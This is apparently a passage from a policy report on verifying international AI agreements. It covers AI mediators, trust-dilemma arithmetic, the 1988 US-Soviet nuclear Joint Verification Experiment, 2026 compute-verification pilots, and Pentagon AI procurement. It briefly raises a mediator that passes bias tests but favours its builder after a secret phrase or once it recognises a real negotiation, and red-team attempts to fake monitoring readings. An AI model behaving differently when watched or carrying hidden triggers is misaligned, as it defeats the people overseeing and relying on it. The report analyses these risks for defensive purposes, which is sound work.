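Researchers can measure whether a mediator is useful by asking group members if they like the result. Neutrality between states is harder to show, because it depends on what deals a fair mediator would have proposed, which nobody sees. A country may be pleased with an agreement even though it got less than it could have, like the people with the weaker model in Anthropic's market experiment.

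Governments could test a mediator for bias by giving it the same invented dispute twice with the countries' names swapped. Detecting a small bias would take many trials. If a fair mediator favored each side in half of the cases and a biased one favored its builder's country in 52%, testers would need about 4,900 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They could simulate that many, but a mediator might pass the test and still favor one side after a phrase that only its builder knew, or when it recognized that a negotiation was real.

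Rivals can trust a mediator less than a verifier in one respect, because each government can read the mediator's proposal, ask its own experts and other AI systems about it, and refuse it. A government can't check a verifier's report this way if the report is about a building it cannot enter. However, certifying a mediator is at least as hard as certifying a verifier, because a mediator works best when each side reveals the worst deal it would accept, and the other side could use that information immediately if it leaked. Governments could start by telling an AI mediator only what they would tell a human mediator from a third country, though they would lose some of the benefit.

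### How much trust is enough

No verifier will be perfect, so governments need to know how much confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that fairly weak verification could support an agreement not to build superintelligence, because the choice between racing and restraint is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects.

Let a be a state's payoff if both cooperate, b if it defects alone, c if both defect and d if it cooperates alone. If it believes the other will cooperate with probability p, it can expect pa + (1 − p)d from cooperating and pb + (1 − p)c from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when p(a − b) ≥ (1 − p)(c − d), so the lowest sufficient level of trust is

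p* = (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d))

The numerator is what a state loses if it trusts a rival that cheats, and a − b is what it loses if it cheats on a rival that would have kept its word. With a = 10, c = 2 and d = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50 when b = 8 and 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25 when b = 4. A state therefore needs less trust when winning the race alone is less attractive.

A verifier raises trust when it reports no violations. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 40% likely to comply, and the verifier catches 60% of violations without raising false alarms. In 100 such cases, the rival complies in 40 and cheats undetected in 24. After a clean report, the government should be about 63% confident (40/64) that its rival is complying. The next table gives the detection rate that would make a clean report sufficient for a government that starts from 40%.

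| Payoff from defecting alone (b) | Trust needed (p*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | None |
| 6 | 33% | None |
| 8 | 50% | 33% |
| 9 | 67% | 67% |
| 9.8 | 91% | 93% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough | No rate is enough by building trust alone |

Doubts about authentication lower the detection rate. A verifier that would catch 95% of violations catches only 76% if there is a one-in-five chance that the rival has rigged it to miss them all. That rate is enough if b is 9 but not if b is 9.8.

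Imperfect verification can therefore suffice in a trust dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman's explanation needs correcting. They say the threshold falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable compared with mutual defection, but the formula does not contain that difference. If a rises from 10 to 20 and b from 8 to 18, the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection grows from 8 to 18, but the threshold stays at 50%. The threshold falls only if mutual restraint gains value relative to winning alone, or if the advantage of a mutual race over holding back alone shrinks.

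Their own example has a much lower threshold of 1/9, or about 11%. This uses the payoffs as the text describes them, a = 10, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0, because the printed table swaps the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone. The threshold is low mainly because b is low, which reflects their view that even a lone racer risks war, loss of control of its AI and the end of democracy at home.

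Skeptics dispute that value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other side does. It assumes that states care about relative power, and see domination by a rival as an immediate danger and uncontrolled AI as a later one. Gan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would gain 0.7 by cheating even if it were certain its rival was honest.

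More trust cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, but imperfect monitoring may still deter cheating if the other side can find out and respond in time. Wagman (2026) takes this view in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that a pact only has to make cheating detectable and the consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough. The most monitoring that either country would pay for catches only about 49% of violations within the initial 12-month window, so a government that insisted on catching 90% would find no affordable agreement.

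*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma as one of four possibilities. Which one applies depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad uncontrolled AI would be. If national leaders think uncontrolled AI would be bad enough, each country pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less and the countries are nearly level, racing can be the only stable outcome. In the fourth case, the country ahead pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. A verifier would reveal the trailing country's program but not remove that country's reason for racing. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause look limited today but are becoming more likely as concern about AI grows.

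In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore races. A verifier could reverse this decision without providing near certainty, as long as it brought the 20% below 10%. If American leaders thought their own chance of losing control was only 1%, the verifier would have to bring the risk from China below 1%.

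## Joint verification experiments and trial periods

Governments don't have to guess how well a verifier works. Two rivals can measure its accuracy together before either agrees to rely on it.

In a joint experiment, both sides test a verification method under rules they have negotiated, before any treaty obliges them to accept the method's findings. A demonstration by one side is easier to arrange, but the other side may suspect that the organizers chose easy conditions. Treaty inspections come later, when a bad result may be evidence of a violation as well as a reason to improve the equipment. Rivals can also use a method for a fixed trial period and then decide whether to keep it.

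In 1988, American and Soviet scientists ran joint verification experiments with nuclear explosions to settle an argument about a treaty their governments had signed in 1974.

### The disputed size of Soviet tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to respect the limits while the treaties awaited ratification.

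American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. According to Cochran's *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990), these estimates were uncertain by a factor of two in 1974. If analysts estimated a yield of 150 kilotons, they could be 95% confident only that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons.

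The estimates were also too high on average. Analysts had used American tests in Nevada to learn how yield relates to seismic waves, and the rock there weakens the waves more than the rock in Kazakhstan does. Equal explosions therefore looked larger at the Soviet site. In a typical formula, seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 when the yield rises tenfold. If the correction for geology was 0.2 magnitude units too small, a legal test of 120 kilotons would look like one of 120 × 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 220 kilotons.

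In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a likely violation. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the apparent violations to geology and called the claims of cheating incorrect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that analysts could accurately compare Soviet tests at one site with each other, because the same distortion affected them all, and that the pattern of these tests strongly suggested violations.

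Analysts could use such comparisons to identify the largest Soviet test. To tell whether it exceeded 150 kilotons, they also needed at least one Soviet explosion whose yield they knew from another source.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The first joint monitoring of nuclear testing was a private effort. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Two months later the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that foreigners could place seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an astonishing reversal. Soviet resistance to inspections had kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

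On May 28, 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. They wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that an American university team established the first station on July 9. The stations were to run for a year, and the partners would then decide whether to continue (*Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*).

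Rivals therefore went from agreement to working equipment in six weeks. This is strong evidence that joint adoption need not be slow, but the conditions were unusually easy. The US government was not a partner, so no American agency had to approve the choice of method. A seismometer many miles from a test site cannot reveal how a bomb is built, and the Soviet Union was not testing at the time. Even so, although the Soviet government supported the agreement, the plan to open the Soviet site before the American one met strong opposition in the Politburo. Velikhov had urged the Americans to come within about a month, long before a Soviet team could expect to work in Nevada.

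The stations had political effects within weeks. On August 8 Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording to the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet halt continued. American testing went on, but the private trial became official in less than two years, when the US government began paying for the stations through a joint research program in April 1988.

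### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Soviet Union favored seismology, while the United States favored CORRTEX, a hydrodynamic method that estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave close to the bomb. Engineers lower a cable into a hole a few yards from the bomb. The explosion destroys the cable from the bottom up, and the engineers calculate the shock wave's speed from how fast the cable shortens. Lamb notes that CORRTEX is more intrusive than seismology because foreign technicians have to work at a secret site near the bomb.

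In 1987 Soviet officials agreed to reconsider their opposition if a trial showed that the method would not reveal how the bomb was made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. That December the two governments decided to hold an experiment at each other's test sites, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | Step |
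|---|---|
| July 1974 | The governments sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
| July 1986 | Scientists from both countries compare methods in Geneva |
| November 1987 | Formal talks on verification begin |
| December 9, 1987 | The governments agree to hold the experiment |
| May 30, 1988 | They sign the rules for it |
| June 28, 1988 | They exchange data on past tests |
| August 17, 1988 | Both sides measure an explosion in Nevada |
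| September 14, 1988 | Both sides measure an explosion at Semipalatinsk |
| June 1990 | The governments sign the verification protocols |
| December 11, 1990 | The treaty enters into force |

The rules filled 105 pages. Both teams would use both methods at each site and share the data. Each government also revealed the yields of five of its past tests and supplied geological data and rock samples from its test area. American officials had never seen official Soviet yields before.

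Much of the work in Nevada went into protecting secrets. The 45 Soviet staff lived in a government outpost and commuted to the drilling site. Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and fences and armed guards protected the cables leading to the bomb. Each side could search the other's luggage. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet government complained and the three did not return, but the experiment went ahead.

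The hosts also made concessions to the visitors' need for authentication. The Soviet Union let American military transport planes land at Semipalatinsk and let the American team bring its own drilling rig, so the Americans could drill their measuring hole exactly as they wanted.

The experiment improved seismology, although the American government had mainly wanted to promote CORRTEX. Once analysts knew the yields of some Soviet explosions, they could correct their seismic formulas for the local rock. Cochran counted at least ten explosions with known yields at Semipalatinsk, including the one in the experiment, five that the Soviet government had disclosed, and four from a Soviet publication. The next table uses Cochran's estimates of uncertainty and treats them all as 95% ranges.

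| Method | Access needed | Uncertainty | True yield if the measurement is 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, 1974 | None | Factor of two | 75 to 300 |
| Hydrodynamic cable | A hole near the bomb | About 30% | 115 to 195 |
| Seismometers inside the country, with known past yields | Stations away from the test site | About 15% | 130 to 173 |

Cochran worked for the NRDC and had helped set up its stations, so these figures come from a supporter of seismology. But if they are roughly right, a short period of intrusive access made a much less intrusive method good enough for later use. The protocols gave the two methods equal weight.

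The disclosures were also relevant to the charge of Soviet cheating. Cochran told the Senate that there was overwhelming evidence against the charge. That evidence included a review that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published before the experiment, which found Soviet testing consistent with the limit. Soviet officials did not object to publishing the experiment's results, but the American government kept them classified, so outsiders could not check them.

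Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, considered personal contact with American nuclear physicists the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, recalled that the teams built trust step by step and that the experience was key to all their later cooperation. These contacts probably made it easier to settle details later, though participants in a famous project are likely to remember it warmly.

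### Whether the experiment sped up the treaty

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification. The dates make this plausible, because the first explosion came only eight months after the decision to hold the experiment, and the treaty entered into force three years after that decision.

Politics contributed more to the 13-year delay before the decision. President Carter sought a complete test ban instead of pursuing the treaty's entry into force, and the Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification until it began negotiating new protocols in 1987 (Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). The Soviet Union refused on-site checks until the Gorbachev era. Distrust of the available methods also contributed, but American officials had considered a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate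 in 1974. A small violation would have gained weapons designers little because they did not need to test warheads at full yield.

A lack of political will therefore explains most of the 16 years. Once both leaders wanted an agreement, the process still took three years, but only nine months of that went to building the equipment and carrying out the two explosions.

The experiment may also have delayed the final step. In June 1988 the protocol for peaceful explosions was nearly ready, but Soviet negotiators insisted on completing the experiment before settling the protocol for weapons tests, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). After the second explosion, American officials announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library). The two governments signed the protocols almost 21 months later.

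Cochran went further and called the American demand for hydrodynamic measurements a political tactic to head off a complete test ban. The evidence was that Frank Gaffney, a former defense official under Reagan, wrote in September 1988 that the more time was wasted on discussions and experiments about yields, the easier it would be "to stave off" stricter limits. His remark shows how an opponent of an agreement could support a trial to delay the agreement, but it does not prove that the whole administration had this motive.

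### Experiments that no treaty was waiting for

A trial can succeed technically and still lead to no agreement. In July 1989 the NRDC and Soviet scientists tested ways to detect a real nuclear warhead on a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. An instrument on the ship recorded gamma rays from the warhead's uranium and plutonium, and a detector on a helicopter measured neutrons from a distance. The Soviet government supplied the warhead over the objections of Yuli Khariton, a founder of its bomb program.

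The experiment showed that inspectors could detect a warhead, and von Hippel and colleagues describe it as one of several visits that made Soviet military sites more open. But it did not create an inspection system for such missiles. When the two governments signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991, they covered nuclear cruise missiles at sea in separate declarations that were not verified. The test also did not solve the problem of certification for routine inspections, because the instrument recorded the full gamma-ray pattern.

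In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began studying whether a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. They swapped roles for an exercise in 2009, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain sending the inspectors. A harmless radioactive source took the place of the warhead. They also designed an information barrier together and held another exercise in Britain in 2010.

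These exercises did not commit either country to a treaty. Because the countries were allies and faced no deadline, they could make mistakes without serious consequences and spend years on procedure. The exercises produced practical knowledge for a future agreement, but they could not show whether hostile governments would accept the same equipment. The 1988 experiment was a better test of this question because the participants were rivals and had a specific treaty to complete.

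### AI verification pilots in 2026

Current AI pilots are closer to the British-Norwegian exercises than to the Soviet-American one. They test equipment under realistic conditions, but they do not involve two rival governments.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is building a testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month program. It starts by adding monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, while they do ordinary work for the institute. The system is supposed to verify three claims:

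- the chips are where the operator says they are;
- they are doing the jobs that the operator has declared;
- they are running the declared AI model.

The host institute also runs an independent red team, which tries to defeat the system by faking readings, sending data out undetected and tampering with the hardware. The institute writes the test plan and does not show it to Lucid in advance. Lucid repairs what it can afterward, and the results become public even if the system fails. The partners agree on the rules for publication before testing begins, which should prevent an argument over secrecy like the one that followed the 1988 experiment.

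Lucid has also set targets in advance. The system should detect unauthorized movement of the chips and any network traffic above approved limits. It should also use the chips' power consumption to estimate how much computing they do, to within 10%.

How much error is acceptable depends on what a cheater could do with it. A few extra kilotons of yield were of little use to a weapons designer, but a persistent 10% error in a data center with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a great deal of forbidden research. Lucid's overlapping checks should reduce this risk, and the red team can find out by how much.

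Lucid says that the system is not ready for a treaty. A data center with 100,000 chips would be 6,250 times as large as the testbed, and nobody has worked out how to install and check so many devices. The system also cannot detect work on chips that the operator has not declared.

Amodo is building its recomputation pilot, which reruns declared work, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with a statistical method that allows for harmless differences between runs. Other Amodo teams are working on power analysis, tap design, and ways to prove that an operator has erased a chip's memory.

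Amodo has also published an assessment of how far each part of this work has progressed. Lucid summarizes it as follows.

| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Basic algorithms | Significant progress |
| Security of the servers that rerun the work | Not on track |
| Reporting of verification results | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
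| Adversarial testing of recomputation | Not started |

The less developed parts are mostly those needed to turn an algorithm into something a rival could trust. They also require detailed agreement between host and inspectors, as the drilling, fences and luggage searches did in 1988. Governments could begin negotiating such procedures now, while engineers improve the technology.

By early December 2026 neither company had published results from its pilot. No publicly known pilot includes the Chinese government or a Chinese company. The closest thing to one is the November paper by Shih and colleagues, which has American and Chinese co-authors but does not announce an experiment. The incident channel that ABC News reported in September could help the two governments talk during an emergency, but it does not test a verifier.

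### Proposals for trial inspections

Governments could also try out inspections before the technology is ready. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits and inspections of data centers as a step toward an international AI agency, which would set safety standards and monitor compliance. According to the paper, the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and American fears of espionage.

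A trial among allies would be quicker to arrange, and the group could offer access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. It could train inspectors and reveal practical problems, such as how long it takes to count chips in a large building. But it would provide little evidence about whether China would admit the inspectors, and China might see a procedure that American allies had already perfected as a demand that was not open to negotiation.

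In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton, the head of Amodo, urges the British government to join existing pilots before starting its own. Amodo would benefit from this, but a government partner could fill a gap, because engineers can test whether a device works, but officials have to decide what evidence they would accept and who may carry equipment into a secure building.

### How much a trial can establish

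A trial needs many attempts at cheating to show that a verifier catches most cheating. Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts and the verifier catches them all. A verifier with a true detection rate of d would do this with probability d^n, so to be 95% confident that the rate is above d, the testers need d^n to be at most 0.05.

| Detection rate to establish | Attempts that the verifier must catch in a row |
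|---|---|
| 33% | 3 |
| 67% | 8 |
| 93% | 42 |

The first column shows the rates that a government needed in three of the trust dilemmas in the previous section. A short trial could provide enough evidence in the easiest dilemma. In the hardest, the testers would have to make many more attempts if a single one were missed.

The calculation assumes that the red team cheats as cleverly as the rival would. In a joint experiment, each government has a reason to save its best trick for later, so a perfect score may only mean that the verifier catches the tricks both sides were willing to reveal. An independent red team with no plans to cheat has less reason to hold back, so Lucid's arrangement may find more weaknesses than a trial run by two suspicious governments. But those governments may not believe results from a team they did not choose.

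Publishing the failures found in a trial helps engineers fix them, but it also shows potential cheaters what to exploit. A trial can also accidentally reveal other secrets. American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies may have the same fear about letting inspectors near their models. Testers can reduce the risk by using an old model and invented data, but then they learn less about whether a company would admit inspectors to its most valuable system.

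Their small size also limits what trials can show. A critic commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* accepts that engineers have made one model give identical results on every run. Requiring this throughout a large fleet is much harder, because one unpredictable component can change the results and any software update may require new tests. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which supports small trials, replies that a demonstration with off-the-shelf parts can still resemble the real system. This argument is more convincing for the basic design than for installation and upkeep, which get harder as the number of devices grows.

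Despite these limits, a trial can shorten the adoption lag. Each government's experts can begin to build trust in the tool, and staff can start learning to use it, before leaders agree on a treaty. The Soviet and American teams had moved equipment, drilled holes and handled a dispute over contraband before their governments signed the protocols. If two governments need 12 months to test a verifier and do so during negotiations, the agreement can start up to 12 months earlier.

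They lose that saving if they wait for perfect results before committing to anything. If Lucid's 18-month program began in the second half of 2026, it would end in the first half of 2028. AI may already have automated AI research by then, if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right. A joint trial that began only after Lucid's program ended would come even later.

Governments could avoid this wait by starting with cruder measures. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and checking this with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would later allow the data centers to restart. Companies would lose money every month until the trial succeeded, so they would have a strong reason to finish it quickly. These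 losses would also make leaders much less willing to sign the treaty.

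## Procurement and security authorization inside governments

Even after a verifier passed a joint trial, each government would still have to pay for it, sign a contract and approve its access to sensitive computers before using it. The best public evidence on how long this takes comes from the United States, where agencies have been trying to adopt ordinary AI assistants more quickly.

### From purchase to use on a classified network

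Suppose an American military command wants an AI model to summarize intelligence reports on a classified network. It has to complete seven steps.

1. **Requirement.** Officers describe what the tool must do, and their superiors agree that the command needs it.
2. **Budget.** The command finds the money in its current budget or asks for it in a future one.
3. **Contract.** A contracting officer, who has legal power to commit the government's money, invites offers, compares them and signs.
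4. **Security assessment.** Testers look for weaknesses and check the system against the department's security rules.
5. **Authorization to operate.** A senior official reads the results and formally accepts the remaining risk.
6. **Classified hosting.** Engineers install the model on computers cut off from the public internet and connect it to secret data.
7. **Training.** Analysts learn what the model does well and how to notice its mistakes.

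Getting funding can be the slowest step. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies start planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Planning for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027 therefore began around April 2026. A command that discovered a new need in December 2026, too late for that round, would ordinarily wait 22 months for funding, until October 2028.

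An agency can avoid this wait if it can shift existing money or draw on a pooled fund. The Technology Modernization Fund has paid for more than 60 projects in 34 agencies, including one at the State Department that received $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy. But applicants must write detailed multiyear plans, and the fund's legal authority recently lapsed for two months.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 129 contracts related to weapon systems for its report *Defense Contracts* (2018). The time from inviting offers to signing a contract ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

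The security steps suit software that rarely changes. As Brookings explains, an official grants an authorization to operate after an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change to the system typically triggers another assessment. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, also requires most of the work at the start. An AI company that releases a better model every few months may have to repeat part of the process with each release.

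Some steps can overlap. Analysts can practice on an unclassified version while engineers prepare the classified one, and a supplier can assemble its security documents while it negotiates the contract. But the contracting officer can't commit money that the command doesn't have, testers can't finish assessing a system before the command has chosen it, and nobody should load real secrets before an official has accepted the risk. Even if everything else happens in parallel, the schedule can't be shorter than the time needed to find the money, sign the contract, complete the assessment and obtain the authorization.

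### Faster contracts and shared authorizations

The Pentagon can shorten the contract step with an other-transaction agreement, a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Officials use it mainly for prototypes, and if a prototype succeeds, they can often buy the finished product without a new competition. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that relies on these agreements, aims to award them within 60 to 90 days. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a two-year other-transaction agreement with a ceiling of $200 million.

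Agencies can also reuse one another's security work, a practice called reciprocity. If the Army has already assessed a system, the Navy can accept the Army's evidence and test only what differs on its own network. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought recommends making authorizations portable between agencies in *The AI Adoption Gap*. Reciprocity helps later adopters most, so it would do little for the first agency to adopt an unfamiliar verifier.

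The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 to speed up the process. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to extend reciprocity quickly to AI projects and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses a data request from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days.

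### The 30-day target

Hegseth also told the AI office to arrange with suppliers for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. The ability to deliver at that pace is to be a main criterion for choosing future models.

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI assistants, is a partial test. It is meant to serve three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels, and it began with Google's Gemini. On January 20, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described the department's plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Grok joined GenAI.mil 223 days later, on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

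ChatGPT became available the same day. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department approved it for unclassified work after months of security testing.

Both products took far longer than 30 days, but they were new to the portal, and the target concerns the age of the models in use. A company that has already passed the security tests may be able to deliver its next model much faster. The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures on how long such updates take, so outsiders cannot tell whether it usually meets the target.

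Access to a model also doesn't guarantee that staff can use it fully. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official told Vincent (2026) that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read the official's email, and the official could not build agents on it or connect it to other software. This is one person's estimate, but it shows why a tool can be approved well before it becomes useful.

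### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Approval can also end suddenly. The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). One important use was in Maven, which helps analysts sort intelligence and is run by the software company Palantir.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy conflicted with those terms because it required that, within 180 days, AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations.

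| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth asks Anthropic to accept the new terms by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements for classified systems |
| August 27 | A federal judge in California strikes down a parallel designation |
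| September 10 | A Pentagon official says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the March 3 decision by two votes to one |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The early dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) covers the June tests, and Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries the BBC's report.

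The two courts considered different laws. In the Washington case, the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The California judge found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but that ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). By November the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the Washington case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

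The formal finding against Claude came one week after Hegseth's demand, but removing Claude took about seven months, a month more than the order allowed. Vincent describes Claude as already deeply embedded in the systems of the military and its contractors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told her that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. The department now uses several models.

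The replacement is also a rare measure of how fast a determined government can put new AI on classified networks. Michael said in September that the Maven work had moved "months ago," so the most important users waited less than half a year. Soldiers on Maven had compared Grok and ChatGPT with Claude by then, only days after both models reached the unclassified portal. This suggests urgency can matter more than secrecy in deciding who gets a model first.

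A similar dispute over a shared verifier could stop inspections. If the verifier depended on one company's model, that company could object to how a government used it, or a government could ban the company for unrelated reasons. The two governments could guard against this by owning copies of the model or approving a backup model in advance. But both would have to accept each backup, adding to the work before inspections could begin.

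### Evidence that governments lag behind companies

In an April 2025 paper, Vaintrob argues that the federal government lags in adopting AI, based partly on job listings. Private-sector listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Vaintrob attributes the lag to scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing, old computer systems, strict security requirements and weak rewards for officials who take risks.

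She expects the gap to widen, partly because organizations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next version. She also argues that if AI progress accelerates, the gap grows even when the delay stays constant. For example, suppose the length of the longest task AI can complete doubles every six months, and the government's AI is always a year behind that of companies. When companies have AI that can handle four-hour tasks, the government's can handle one-hour tasks, a gap of three hours. Two years later, the figures are 64 hours and 16, a gap of 48 hours.

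The evidence for the present gap is suggestive but limited. Job listings measure hiring, so they can miss heavy AI use by an agency that pays contractors for it. The average also hides large differences within government, since Forethought estimates that the Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob focuses more on civilian agencies because they are slower.

Brookings found much faster growth a year later. Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, though clearer reporting rules account for some of the increase. Five large agencies were responsible for more than half. Nearly 60% of the uses with available information were still pilots or had not started, which suggests agencies find it easier to begin a project than to finish one. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, so these figures are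 of little use for judging the offices that would handle a verifier for military AI.

Staff shortages would probably affect a verifier more than an office assistant, because each government needs its own experts to judge whether it can trust the equipment. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Since the start of 2025, it has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

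Government technologists told Brookings that supportive supervisors and White House directives helped them move projects forward. An official who fears blame for a failed experiment may demand another review, and a clear order from senior leaders can remove that fear without changing any rule. A lack of political support therefore causes some of the delays that appear to be procedural.

### The dangers of haste

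Faster adoption also carries risks. Vaintrob supports steady adoption but warns that officials may cut corners if they wait until a crisis and then rush. They would have less time to test systems and train staff. They would also depend more on a few companies with better technology than their own. A company whose AI ran essential government work could resist oversight or influence policy. Other countries might also see rapid American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

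In Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, the Department of War tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that may not always behave as intended. Defense One (2026) points out that the "any lawful use" rule holds AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force.

Civilian agencies already skip some safeguards. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that agencies had put into operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how they managed risks. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies tested these systems, though they may have.

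Errors in a verifier would be especially harmful because a false accusation of cheating could end an agreement, whereas a poor summary from an office assistant may waste an afternoon. Governments that rushed a verifier into use might therefore gain a few months but lose the trust that the verifier was supposed to provide.

### How China buys and approves AI

Much of the public evidence about the Chinese military's use of AI comes from its procurement notices. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University studied 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not the large state-owned arms makers.

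For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown researchers McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 award notices for Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense research institutes won the most work, but newer private firms and civilian universities also won a good deal. So the People's Liberation Army, like the Pentagon, depends partly on commercial suppliers.

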